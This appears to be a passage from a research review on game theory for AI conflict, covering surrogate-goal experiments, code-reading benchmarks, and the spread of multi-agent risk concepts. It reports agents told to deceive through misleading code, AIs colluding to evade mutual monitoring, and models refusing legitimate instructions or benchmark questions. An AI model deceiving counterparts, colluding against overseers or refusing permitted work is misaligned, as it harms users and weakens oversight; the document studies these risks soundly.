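In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and three colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal, one of the theory's mechanisms, by making them respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) when they published their results in April 2026.

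The team used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. Every scenario comes with three alternative threats:

- The *default threat* harms the target. For example, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
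- The *surrogate threat* costs the threatener just as much but does the target no harm. ScamCo will burn the same amount of its own money.
- The *pointless threat* is also harmless, but it has nothing to do with the surrogate goal. A threatener might promise to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model decides whether the target should give in. It should treat the surrogate threat like the default threat but ignore the pointless threat, since otherwise anyone could extort money by threatening to do something harmless, such as baking.

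The political candidate's agent cared slightly more about burnt money than about attack adverts. The team instead wanted the models to care equally about both kinds of threat, which leaves a threatener indifferent between them. They chose this target because they thought an exact match was harder to achieve, and that a developer could easily modify the methods afterwards to make the agent give in to default threats less often.

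### Giving the models a default

In early trials, some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. Either habit would have spoiled the experiment, because a model that treats all threats alike already responds to threats to burn money as it does to threats to spread rumours. The team suspects that the second habit comes from the training data. People rarely threaten to do something unless they think the target would mind, so a model predicting what happens next could reasonably guess that the target gives in.

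The team therefore wrote a long prompt that told the models to act rationally for the user, ignore threats that do the user no harm, and always give in to highly effective threats. They also had to explain that "burning money" meant setting fire to banknotes, because some models took it to mean wasting money.

So the default behaviour in this study came partly from the prompt. The experiment can show that a method makes models respond to one kind of threat as they do to another, but it provides little evidence about how the same models would handle extortion without that prompt.

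### Measuring the match

Let *p* be the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat, and *q* the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error in a scenario is (*q* − *p*)², and a method's score is the average error over all scenarios. A gap of 3 percentage points in every scenario gives a score of about 0.001.

Squaring makes large gaps count for more. Suppose one method is 3 points off in each of 100 scenarios, and another is 30 points off in 10 scenarios and perfect in the other 90. Both have an average gap of 3 points, but the first scores 0.0009 and the second 0.009.

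The team couldn't observe *p* and *q* directly, so they asked for 20 responses to each threat and counted how often the model gave in. With so few responses, chance alone creates large gaps. If a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, the squared gap between the two observed frequencies still averages 0.025, which is what a real gap of 16 points would produce. To correct for this, the team subtracted an estimate of the chance variation. With 20 responses to each threat and observed frequencies *x* and *y*, the estimated error is

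> (x − y)² − x(1 − x)/19 − y(1 − y)/19

If the model gives in 12 times out of 20 to one threat and 8 times out of 20 to the other, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015. If the counts are 10 and 11, the estimate is about −0.024. A true squared gap can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average, so their errors largely cancel over many scenarios.

### Four ways to build the goal in

The simplest method was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to treat the two kinds of threat identically, and gave examples of texts that do and don't contain a surrogate threat.

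The team also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In April 2024, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest version, they collected the model's answers to default threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. These answers fit the new questions awkwardly because they never mention surrogate goals, but the method worked surprisingly well. GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than answers from GPT-4, although GPT-4 was more capable.

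The team also built scaffolding that splits the task into three steps and starts a new conversation for each.

1. Detection: the model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. Translation: if it does, the model rewrites the text with a default threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. Response: the model decides whether to give in to the threat in the rewritten text. If the detection step found no surrogate threat, it responds to the original text.

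For example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless her publisher adds $300,000 to the budget for promoting her books. The translation step turns this into a threat to leave the publisher, which would also cost her $500,000.

The separate conversations matter because the model that responds never receives the surrogate threat. If detection and translation work perfectly, its answers must match its answers to default threats, since it is answering the same kind of question. With a single prompt, the model can recognize that burning the money won't hurt the user, so it may refuse to give in.

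The last method used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 that the team had fine-tuned for translation on 71 scenarios.

### How well the methods worked

This surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent more likely to save money from a fire when nobody has made a threat. To test this, the team generated another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but there is no threat. The fire is accidental in 950 of them and deliberate in 266, often as part of performance art. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money.

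| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change when nobody makes a threat | Scores on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without | Lower for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or no change |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model | Little or no change |

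The ranking for matching threats was the same across the language models. Fine-tuning the translation step also gave much better results than the single prompt. But the ordinary version of GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to default threats almost unchanged and didn't make the models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The single prompt considerably changed how the models responded to default threats, and its effect on their responses to pointless threats varied by model.

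The benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of them but the similarly capable GPT-4 did not, apparently because Claude refused more questions. The team also checked whether the methods changed the models' attitudes, using 100 statements on each of 22 themes such as narcissism and the desire for power. The attitudes hardly changed, but only 197 of the 2,200 statements received a valid answer from every combination of model and method, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the test suggests.

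The team favours the three-step method because it matches threats almost as well as fine-tuning does, and when there is no surrogate threat, the model gets the same question it would get without the method.

### Why a small mismatch can matter

Even a gap of 3 percentage points could be enough to stop a surrogate goal from working. In the earlier example, the blackmailer threatens to spend $100 on adverts unless the candidate's agent pays him $200. The agent gives in half the time, so he makes $50 on average. If the agent gave in to threats to burn $100 only 47% of the time, he would make $41 on average from those threats (0.47 × 200 − 0.53 × 100), so he would stick to adverts. Even if he had to burn only $95, he would make less than $44. He would prefer threatening to burn money only if the amount were below about $83.

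If the agent instead gives in too often, 53% of the time, he switches to burning money and makes $59. The candidate is then safe from adverts but has become a more profitable target.

These errors needn't cancel out over many scenarios, because a threatener can choose whichever threat works better in each one. But few threateners could estimate an agent's responses this precisely unless they could test a copy of it many times. A developer can also leave a margin for error by making the agent less likely to give in to default threats. But the team notes that if a threatener then ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the agent's responses to real threats will have changed for no benefit.

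### What the surrogate-goal tests leave out

The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow the single prompt well enough to make scaffolding unnecessary, or they might refuse to give in because they are better at noticing that burnt money doesn't hurt the user.

The scenarios also make translation easier than it would be in practice. The background to David's story mentions that ScamCo could spread rumours and how much this would cost, which gives the model a likely threat to substitute. A real blackmailer who threatens to burn money has no reason to mention what he would have done otherwise. Without that information, the model might substitute a threat that he could never have carried out, which would give him more bargaining power than he had before.

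The model could only give in or refuse. With more options, the candidate's agent might answer attack adverts with positive ones, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. A default threat might also draw in a third party whom burning money would not affect. The team acknowledges that the right behaviour is much harder even to define in such cases. They suggest measuring instead how much other agents can extract by making each kind of threat.

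The threateners in the published results also don't explain why the target should care about burnt money, although the team's dataset has an option in which they do.

The study's biggest omission is a threatener that examines the agent, decides whether to believe in its surrogate goal and chooses which threat to make. The study therefore shows that a developer can build most of the required behaviour into a model, at least in simple cases, but it doesn't test the theory's prediction that threateners will target the surrogate goal instead.

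### Whether models can read each other's strategies

Program equilibrium avoids this problem with belief if the players can read each other's programs correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability before letting models play. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model reads a program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner get the correct answer by running the program.

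The name "TitForTat" reveals a program's strategy, so the models were also tested on two disguised versions of the code. One has no comments and uses uninformative names for the classes (the named building blocks of the code). In the other, random strings replace almost every name. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions by models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
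|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models lost only a few points without the names, so they must have understood much of the logic. The smallest models lost more. Reasoning helped some models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

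Conditional cooperation can work even if agents sometimes misread each other's programs. Suppose A's agent cooperates if it judges B's program to be cooperative, and its judgement is right 88% of the time. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, B averages 2.64 with a cooperative program (0.88 × 3) and 1.48 with one that defects (0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1). B does better by cooperating as long as A's agent is right more than about 71% of the time. Most of the models in the table exceed that accuracy even on scrambled code.

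But nobody wrote SPARC's programs to fool a language model. An opponent who wants to exploit A's agent will look for code that the agent misreads, and may find some even if the agent judges 99% of ordinary programs correctly. The benchmark's task is also easier than the theory's. A program that reads its opponent may cooperate with some opponents and defect against others. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with its own copies but defects against unconditional cooperators, so it would count as uncooperative by SPARC's test.

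The models were also less accurate on programs that use random numbers. This could be a problem for Oesterheld's simulating program, which cooperates at random with a small probability so that its simulations don't run forever.

Lin and colleagues rely on the same ability when they use language models as approximate interpreters of other players' source code. Like the surrogate-goal study, this work builds a mechanism that the theory proposes. In the theory, players read each other's code perfectly, but a language model can be wrong about what a program does.

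### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of Kimi K2 agents play open-source games. Each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote a Python program to carry it out. The program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. Afterwards, the agents saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the whole contest ten times.

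The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 by picking up a coin of their own colour and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes one. Cooperation means leaving the other player's coins alone. The training data contains many strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Coin Game an agent has to work out for itself how to move and when to retaliate.

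Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code.

These instructions visibly affected the programs. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, and only they used feints. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main group to imitate their opponents directly. The agents told to maximise their payoff used a mixture of exploitation and defence.

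In both games, the deceptive agents failed to earn substantially more than their opponents. This is encouraging for open-source game theory because it suggests that an agent that can read its opponent's code may be able to defend itself. But the same model played both sides, so neither side was much better at writing or spotting tricks, and a stronger model might well deceive a weaker one.

It's also hard to say how much of the cooperation came from the agents being able to read each other's code. The agents met repeatedly, and each program played ten rounds, so an agent that defected could expect retaliation even from an opponent that had never seen its code. In theory, program equilibrium supports cooperation in a single game, without later retaliation. An experimenter could separate the two effects by running the same contest with the code hidden and comparing the results.

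Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied how a population changes when agents with the three goals compete and the more successful strategies spread. They report that the agents converge to approximate program equilibria. The word "approximate" matters because an experiment can test only the programs that the models write. The result contrasts with an earlier study they cite, in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did not converge to cooperation.

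This part of their work comes closer to testing a prediction than the surrogate-goal study does, because the theory implies that cooperative equilibria exist and the experiment is a search for them. But the theory doesn't imply that agents will find them, so a population that ended up defecting would not have contradicted it either.

### Contracts without conditions

Models can also bind themselves through contracts in ordinary language. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can help models cooperate. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines the quality of the contracts. Language models played a customer and a supplier in six environments and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

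When events were predictable, the contracts were fairly efficient. In some cases, neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. The contracts were much less efficient when chance played a large part. The models never included a contingency clause, such as "if the delivery is late, the price falls by 10%". They also often passed over a better proposal than the one they finally accepted. A simple negotiating procedure in which the parties make gradual concessions produced better contracts than the models did.

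This study borrows a bargaining setting and doesn't test program equilibrium or SPIs. A customer and a supplier usually both want a deal, so an agreement rate of 98% is weak evidence about disputes in which each side can threaten the other. The missing contingency clauses are more relevant, because conditional commitments consist of "if" clauses and these models wrote none, even in environments where they would have been useful. A clause about late deliveries is simpler than one about another agent's commitments, so its absence is more worrying for anyone who expects models to invent conditional commitments unprompted. A developer could try asking for contingency clauses, which might be enough to get models to write them.

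### Testing models for mistakes about SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether current models would make commitments that rule out SPIs, or would reason badly about them. In the Center's agenda, DiGiovanni lists the kinds of failure that the tests should look for. They include:

- making or recommending a commitment that may be incompatible with SPIs, even if the user asked for it
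- failing to suggest an SPI in a situation where one is clearly advisable
- getting factual questions wrong after reading a definition, such as whether a given proposal is an SPI
- rejecting an SPI because of a confused argument about the other side's incentives
- being overconfident about questions on which experts disagree
- making a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs first, despite having a clear reason to do so and enough time and tools.

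The first tests would use ordinary conversations. Later tests would have agents negotiate through subagents, and then in more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. DiGiovanni also wants to test whether simple remedies help, such as giving a model material on SPIs to read before it answers.

Some of these failures are much easier to score than others. A model that misapplies a definition is wrong by any standard. But suppose a user who is negotiating for computing power tells a model to write an agent that demands 60% and never backs down. The user may have a good reason, such as a rival who gives in to firm demands, and a model that refuses would then be disobeying a legitimate instruction. Testers can count obedience as a clear mistake only in a scenario where the commitment is obviously unwise. A fair test might also give credit to a model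 that writes the agent but warns the user about the risk.

Another reason overconfidence is hard to test is that the testers have to know which questions about SPIs are settled, and DiGiovanni describes some of the central definitions as provisional. So few people work on the subject that a disagreement among experts might involve only two or three colleagues.

The reading material could also produce misleading improvements. A model that recommends an SPI straight after reading several pages in favour of SPIs may only be giving the answer the tester seems to want. The improvement would be more convincing if the model also rejected SPIs where they don't work, such as when the other side would respond by demanding more.

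The work is at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, its first brief report was about models' willingness to make commitments. In his guide to the tests, DiGiovanni invites possible collaborators to ask for access to a private code repository. If the tests are less informative than he hopes, the Center plans to put more effort into conceptual research and preparing to automate it.

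Like the contract study, these tests examine how models behave and don't check a theorem. They use ideas about SPIs as a standard for good bargaining, so their value depends on whether that standard is right. The original proofs about SPIs assume that players treat two isomorphic games alike, but DiGiovanni's list doesn't include a test of whether a model does this. The random games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated can't test it either, because they are tables of payoffs that nobody plays. Testing it in a model would take few resources compared with simulating a diplomatic crisis.

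Two copies of the same model may reason in the same way. A model that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if neither can read the other's code. DiGiovanni points to a 2025 dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues on how models reason about decision theory. Such data could help show which models would cooperate with their copies, but a model may act differently when its user's money is at stake than its answers to questions about a dilemma suggest.

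## Which ideas spread: concepts or theorems

Most of the experiments borrow an idea from the theory without relying on its proofs. This fits a modest view of the research, in which its lasting product is a set of useful distinctions, such as between a threat and an offer, or between a promise that others can check and one they can't. On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone deploys a FairBot, as long as developers and officials learn to make these distinctions.

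### The case for a vocabulary

A distinction, such as the one between credible and non-credible commitments, can help anyone who understands it, whereas a theorem helps only people whose situation meets its conditions, which agents built on language models may not meet. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, discussed in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, describes how the company's models should behave. In it, OpenAI publicly commits never to use system messages (standing instructions to a model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The company acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond model behaviour that can be measured directly, because they also concern its intentions in training. A reader who knows what makes a commitment credible will ask what an outsider could check, and will see without any mathematics that users mostly have to trust the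 company.

Distinctions can also prevent mistakes. AIs might fight because they don't trust each other to keep an agreement or because their demands are incompatible, and binding agreements solve only the first problem. An official who doesn't separate the two might hear that AIs will be able to bind themselves to agreements and conclude that they will have no reason to fight.

Vojtěch Kovařík guesses that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) will turn out to be a new description of informal methods. This fits the view that concepts spread more than theorems, because even a new name for an existing practice makes it easier to teach and criticise.

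*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, is the best evidence that such a vocabulary can spread. It sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

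Within about 18 months, others were using the same words. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies them to AI agents that act for people in the creative industries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns of "miscoordination, conflict, or undesirable collusion". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at a 2023 summit, lists "miscoordination and conflict" as a kind of failure in multi-agent systems.

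These are ordinary words, so some authors may have chosen them independently. But the Singapore document cites the 2025 report where it uses them, and Lewis Hammond informally reviewed the international report.

### Using a theorem, using a concept, citing a paper

The spread of three words doesn't show that the theory spread with them. People use a theorem when they rely on its conclusion. They use a concept when it affects how they reason, even if they never see a proof. They cite a paper in passing when their argument would be the same without it.

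Hammond and colleagues do all of these. They rely on theorems when they argue that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally benefits whoever has it. In Chicken, for instance, a driver who visibly commits to daring gets a payoff of 5, because the other driver then does best to swerve. But the papers they cite for this claim, from 2010 and 2013, are general work on commitment that predates the research programme on AI conflict.

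They use a concept when they describe AI agents as devices for making commitments with complicated conditions. One of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until she pays. It works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the files after payment. Because of such dangers, they want researchers to work out which kinds of commitment agents should be free to make, and where.

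Hammond and colleagues cite Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) twice, but don't use the term or explain how the method works. One citation is in a paragraph on cooperative dispositions, where they note that instructing agents to pursue objectives other than their real ones can sometimes guarantee an improvement for everyone. The other, in a different paragraph, is for the principle that players should treat isomorphic games alike.

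That reader would miss a useful warning in the same chapter that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. Surrogate goals are a possible exception, because the candidate in the blackmail example changes her own agent's goals for her own benefit.

### How far each idea got

Conditional commitment is much older than research on AI. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, analysed threats and promises in 1960 as commitments that depend on what the other side does. McAfee and Howard's programs of the 1980s, which check whether the other player's program is a copy of their own, are an example in software.

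Hammond and colleagues credit the recent term "commitment race" to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the problem in 2019. They use it once, for parties that hurry to make incompatible commitments, and give more space to the danger of rigid commitments. Their examples include the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one, and an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators of the US system had a minute to override it but trusted it.

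Surrogate goals first attracted attention within AI safety. Baumann's 2017 post on the idea was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The idea also came up in an 80,000 Hours podcast with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

The distinction between threats and trades also predates the field. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar line between threats and offers in 1969. A threat leaves you worse off than if you had never dealt with the other party, unless you comply, while a trade offers to leave you better off. This comparison needs care in cases like ransomware. Once the hacker has locked the files, his offer to restore them for $200 looks like a trade, but it is extortion when compared with the situation before the attack.

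Hammond and colleagues discuss threats at length without drawing this distinction. In a footnote, they illustrate how hard it is to know which commitments are desirable by comparing a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists to a seller who refuses a low but still profitable offer. The distinction helps here. Blackmailers have less reason to threaten an agent they know never pays. A seller known to reject low offers will get higher prices from some customers but lose deals with others that would have benefited both sides.

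The idea of open-source games spread somewhat further. Hammond and colleagues include the potential transparency of AI agents among their main recommendations for reducing risk. But they add that letting agents read each other's code "has yet to find practical applications".

| Idea | First statement | Experiments | Use by Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Schelling (1960); for programs, McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) | Language models wrote programs that respond to each other's code | Concept used |
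| Commitment races | Kokotajlo (2019) | Indirect: tests of models' willingness to make commitments | Named once |
| Surrogate goals | Oesterheld (2016, unpublished); Baumann (2017) | Researchers built one into language models | Cited in passing, without the name |
| SPIs | Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) | The surrogate-goal experiment | The same citation |
| Open-source games | McAfee and Howard; the name comes from Critch and colleagues (2022) | Contests between programs that language models wrote | Concept used |
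| Threats and trades | Nozick (1969), on threats and offers | Indirect: models had to tell threats to burn money from accidental fires | Threats discussed, distinction not drawn |

None of the six ideas appears in the international report's discussion of multi-agent failures or in the Singapore document's section on multi-agent interaction. The international report left them out even though one of its senior advisers, Vincent Conitzer, knew the theory.

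Even the last column of the table is partly self-citation, because at least five of the report's 44 authors, including Clifton, Conitzer, Kovařík and Oesterheld, have worked on the theory.

### What the words came to mean

The word "conflict" narrowed as it spread. Hammond and colleagues apply it whenever agents with partly different interests fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This covers both a threat that is carried out and a lake that is overfished. Bengio and colleagues give only one example of conflict in their table of reliability failures, and it resembles the lake, with agents failing to manage a shared resource because what is good for each of them is bad for the group.

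Language models do fail in this way. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 language models had to manage shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. But the problem resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players, and an enforceable fishing quota would largely solve it. Someone who learned the word "conflict" from this example wouldn't think of incompatible demands, which are the reason for SPIs.

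The change went further in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which cites Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors. The hazards it describes include collusion, cascading failures and leaks of private information, but no threats or failed negotiations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* keeps more of the original meaning, in which conflict arises when agents with divergent interests can't reach an outcome they all accept. The difference makes sense because copyright holders and AI companies bargain with each other, while a tester can examine an information leak without any bargaining.

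Bengio and colleagues' standards of evidence may also explain what they left out. Their report synthesises scientific findings and makes no specific policy recommendations. They consider the evidence for multi-agent failures in deployed systems limited, and doubt whether research on earlier kinds of software agents applies to agents built on language models. They would be unlikely to include a theory with few experiments behind it, however good it was.

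In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about methods for getting agents to cooperate. They credit the progress to research on multi-agent systems and on agents that learn together by trial and error, but add that these techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems". They also recommend research on trusted hardware that could prove who is running which AI system, so that countries could verify each other's commitments without exposing trade secrets. Game theorists call this idea credible commitment, but the works cited for it are about hardware and verification, so governments can learn of an idea from game theory through work in other fields.

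Duclaux and colleagues have also used the theory to study how to prevent collusion between AIs. Some safety methods have AIs check one another, for example by debating or by monitoring each other's work. If each AI is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the developer wants to prevent them from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat how much agents can learn about one another as something for a designer to control. The early theorists mostly saw mutual transparency as a way to help agents cooperate, whereas a developer worried about collusion would want less of it. The same theorems can be used for both purposes, but a slogan such as "transparency builds trust" cannot.

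### Rules that companies write for their models

The ideas would have more direct effects if developers put them into their models' rules. The table covers only experiments and expert reports, so it can't show whether any developer has done this.

The researchers and the people who write such rules can be closely connected. *Claude's constitution* describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. Amanda Askell is its primary author, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose views on automating alignment research came up earlier, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic lets anyone reuse the text without permission, so if one developer wrote a good clause about surrogate goals, others could copy it.

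But personal ties don't show that a company uses any of the six ideas. A rule in its specification that depends on one of them would, such as an exception that lets a model adopt a surrogate goal, or a warning against locking in a demand before checking what the other side has committed to. A rule against blackmailing people wouldn't count, because nobody needs game theory to write it. It may also be too early to expect companies to use SPIs, since DiGiovanni was still planning to pitch them to companies in April 2026.

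### Whether the ideas were borrowed

On the vocabulary view, this research gets credit that may belong to others. Much of what Hammond and colleagues write about commitment and threats rests on older work. They take from political science the idea that an inability to commit is a cause of war. Their example is the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power contributed to the First World War, which Russia might have prevented if it could have credibly promised not to expand its influence. On coercion, they cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1968 work.

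Similar ideas can also have separate origins. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. This resembles the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proposed, but the works Hammond and colleagues cite include 2002 research on contracts between software agents.

The table supports the same conclusion. The ideas that most shaped the report's arguments are the oldest ones, while surrogate goals and SPIs, which owe most to this research, got one sentence that didn't name them. This may be partly because they are new. But old ideas aren't always applied. Programs that read each other's code had been in the literature for about 40 years when Hammond and colleagues noted that nobody had found a practical use for them.

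Clifton's 2020 agenda brought explanations of war from political science to people who build AI, and he later helped organise the 2025 report. AI researchers might have found those explanations without him, but few of them read political science. Clifton contributed by carrying these ideas between fields, which takes work, though this is a smaller contribution than inventing the concepts.

### A distinction that came from the mathematics

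The history of SPIs suggests that researchers need the theorems even if the distinctions are what lasts. The informal idea is appealing because a change that makes everyone better off sounds like something everyone would accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer had to define exactly what an SPI improves on, and this exposed the *justification gap*, the lack of a proof that a player should prefer an SPI to options other than the default. Without a formal definition, researchers could easily have missed the problem, since "safe" and "improvement" both sound reassuring.

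The attempt to close the gap also led to a distinction between a rival that demands more because you *did* take part and one that demands more because it *expected* you to. A developer can use this distinction without following a proof, but it probably would not have occurred to anyone who wasn't trying to write one. The mathematics also revealed a limit on what renegotiation can guarantee, which people would have been unlikely to find by intuition.

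Some corrections didn't need a theorem. Kovařík used a story about bandits and a table of eight payoffs to show how SPIs can encourage tougher bargaining. Formal habits can also mislead. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research argues that common ways of framing bargaining problems are confused, especially the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. It recommends asking instead what agents might reasonably believe. For example, two drivers are most likely to crash when each expects the other to swerve, which is not an equilibrium.

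The choice between concepts and theorems is partly a false one, because formal work is a way to find out which conceptual distinctions matter. Most people who benefit from that work may only ever see the distinctions.

### Whether anyone acts on them

This vocabulary can reduce conflict only if people act on it. So far, its visible effects are on what people study. Legal scholars and people who classify benchmarks use the three failure modes or the seven risk factors, and the Singapore document is meant to inform research funding. There is no comparable evidence that learning about commitment races has led a company to change how an agent bargains.

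In some cases, action came before the vocabulary of AI conflict. Hammond and colleagues want to keep humans involved when AI could make dangerous commitments, and their clearest example is control of nuclear weapons. US lawmakers had already introduced legislation on this in 2023, and they had little need of the theory to see the danger.

Researchers could test whether knowing this vocabulary helps engineers prevent conflict. They could give one of two groups of engineers a two-page explanation of credible commitments, incompatible demands and SPIs, then ask both groups to write instructions for negotiating agents. Pairs of agents from each group would bargain, and the researchers would count how often both sides committed to incompatible demands. If the explanation halved these failures, two pages of definitions might prevent more conflict than a theorem that no engineer reads, but if it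 made no difference, the vocabulary would only be a convenience for authors. DiGiovanni already plans something similar with AI models, which would read about SPIs before answering questions.

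## What became of earlier theoretical alignment research

We can also judge whether the theory of AI conflict will change how people build AI by looking at what happened to similar research. The rule for choosing cases should be set first, because otherwise it would be easy to pick only famous successes or only abandoned projects.

A reasonable rule is to count formal or conceptual alignment work that researchers began without a particular AI design in mind and published by the end of 2021. That cutoff gives others about five years to use the work. Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) don't count, because the comparison is meant to predict their future. Seven well-known cases fit: logical induction, embedded agency, a new decision theory, corrigibility, mesa-optimisation, and two sets of theorems about AIs that seek resources or power.

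### Agent foundations

Most of these cases have some connection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2013 it began to concentrate on *agent foundations*, which aimed to clear up basic confusions about how an ideal agent would reason and act, and to do so before anyone built a very powerful one.

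Logical induction (2016) concerns uncertainty about mathematics. A program that hasn't had time to calculate a distant digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, but standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. MIRI's researchers imagined traders who bet on mathematical statements at odds set by the program's probabilities. They required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement but is far too slow for practical use.

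"Embedded Agency" (2018) describes problems that arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. An AI planning its own upgrade, for example, can't treat what it is reasoning about as separate from itself, as a chess program can with the board. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so it recommends cooperating with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MIRI's researchers also worked on programs that cooperate through Löb's theorem.

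### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this research had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

The institute then gave up on technical research as its main route to safety. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists public communication and policy as the new top priority, because MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, explaining that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking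 Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" his team. The process leading to that decision and his later job hunt had used up much of his research time that year.

MIRI's stated reason was lack of time. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Nobody had refuted logical induction, but theoretical results can still arrive too late to help, which is also a risk for the theory of AI conflict.

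Time may not be the whole explanation, because MIRI also said that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. One employee was more positive in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This was a personal opinion, and an employee has an obvious reason to think well of the institute. Similar research also continued elsewhere. ALTER, an Israeli organisation, reported in 2024 that its American sister project had hired researchers for mathematical work on AI safety.

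### Two concepts that travelled

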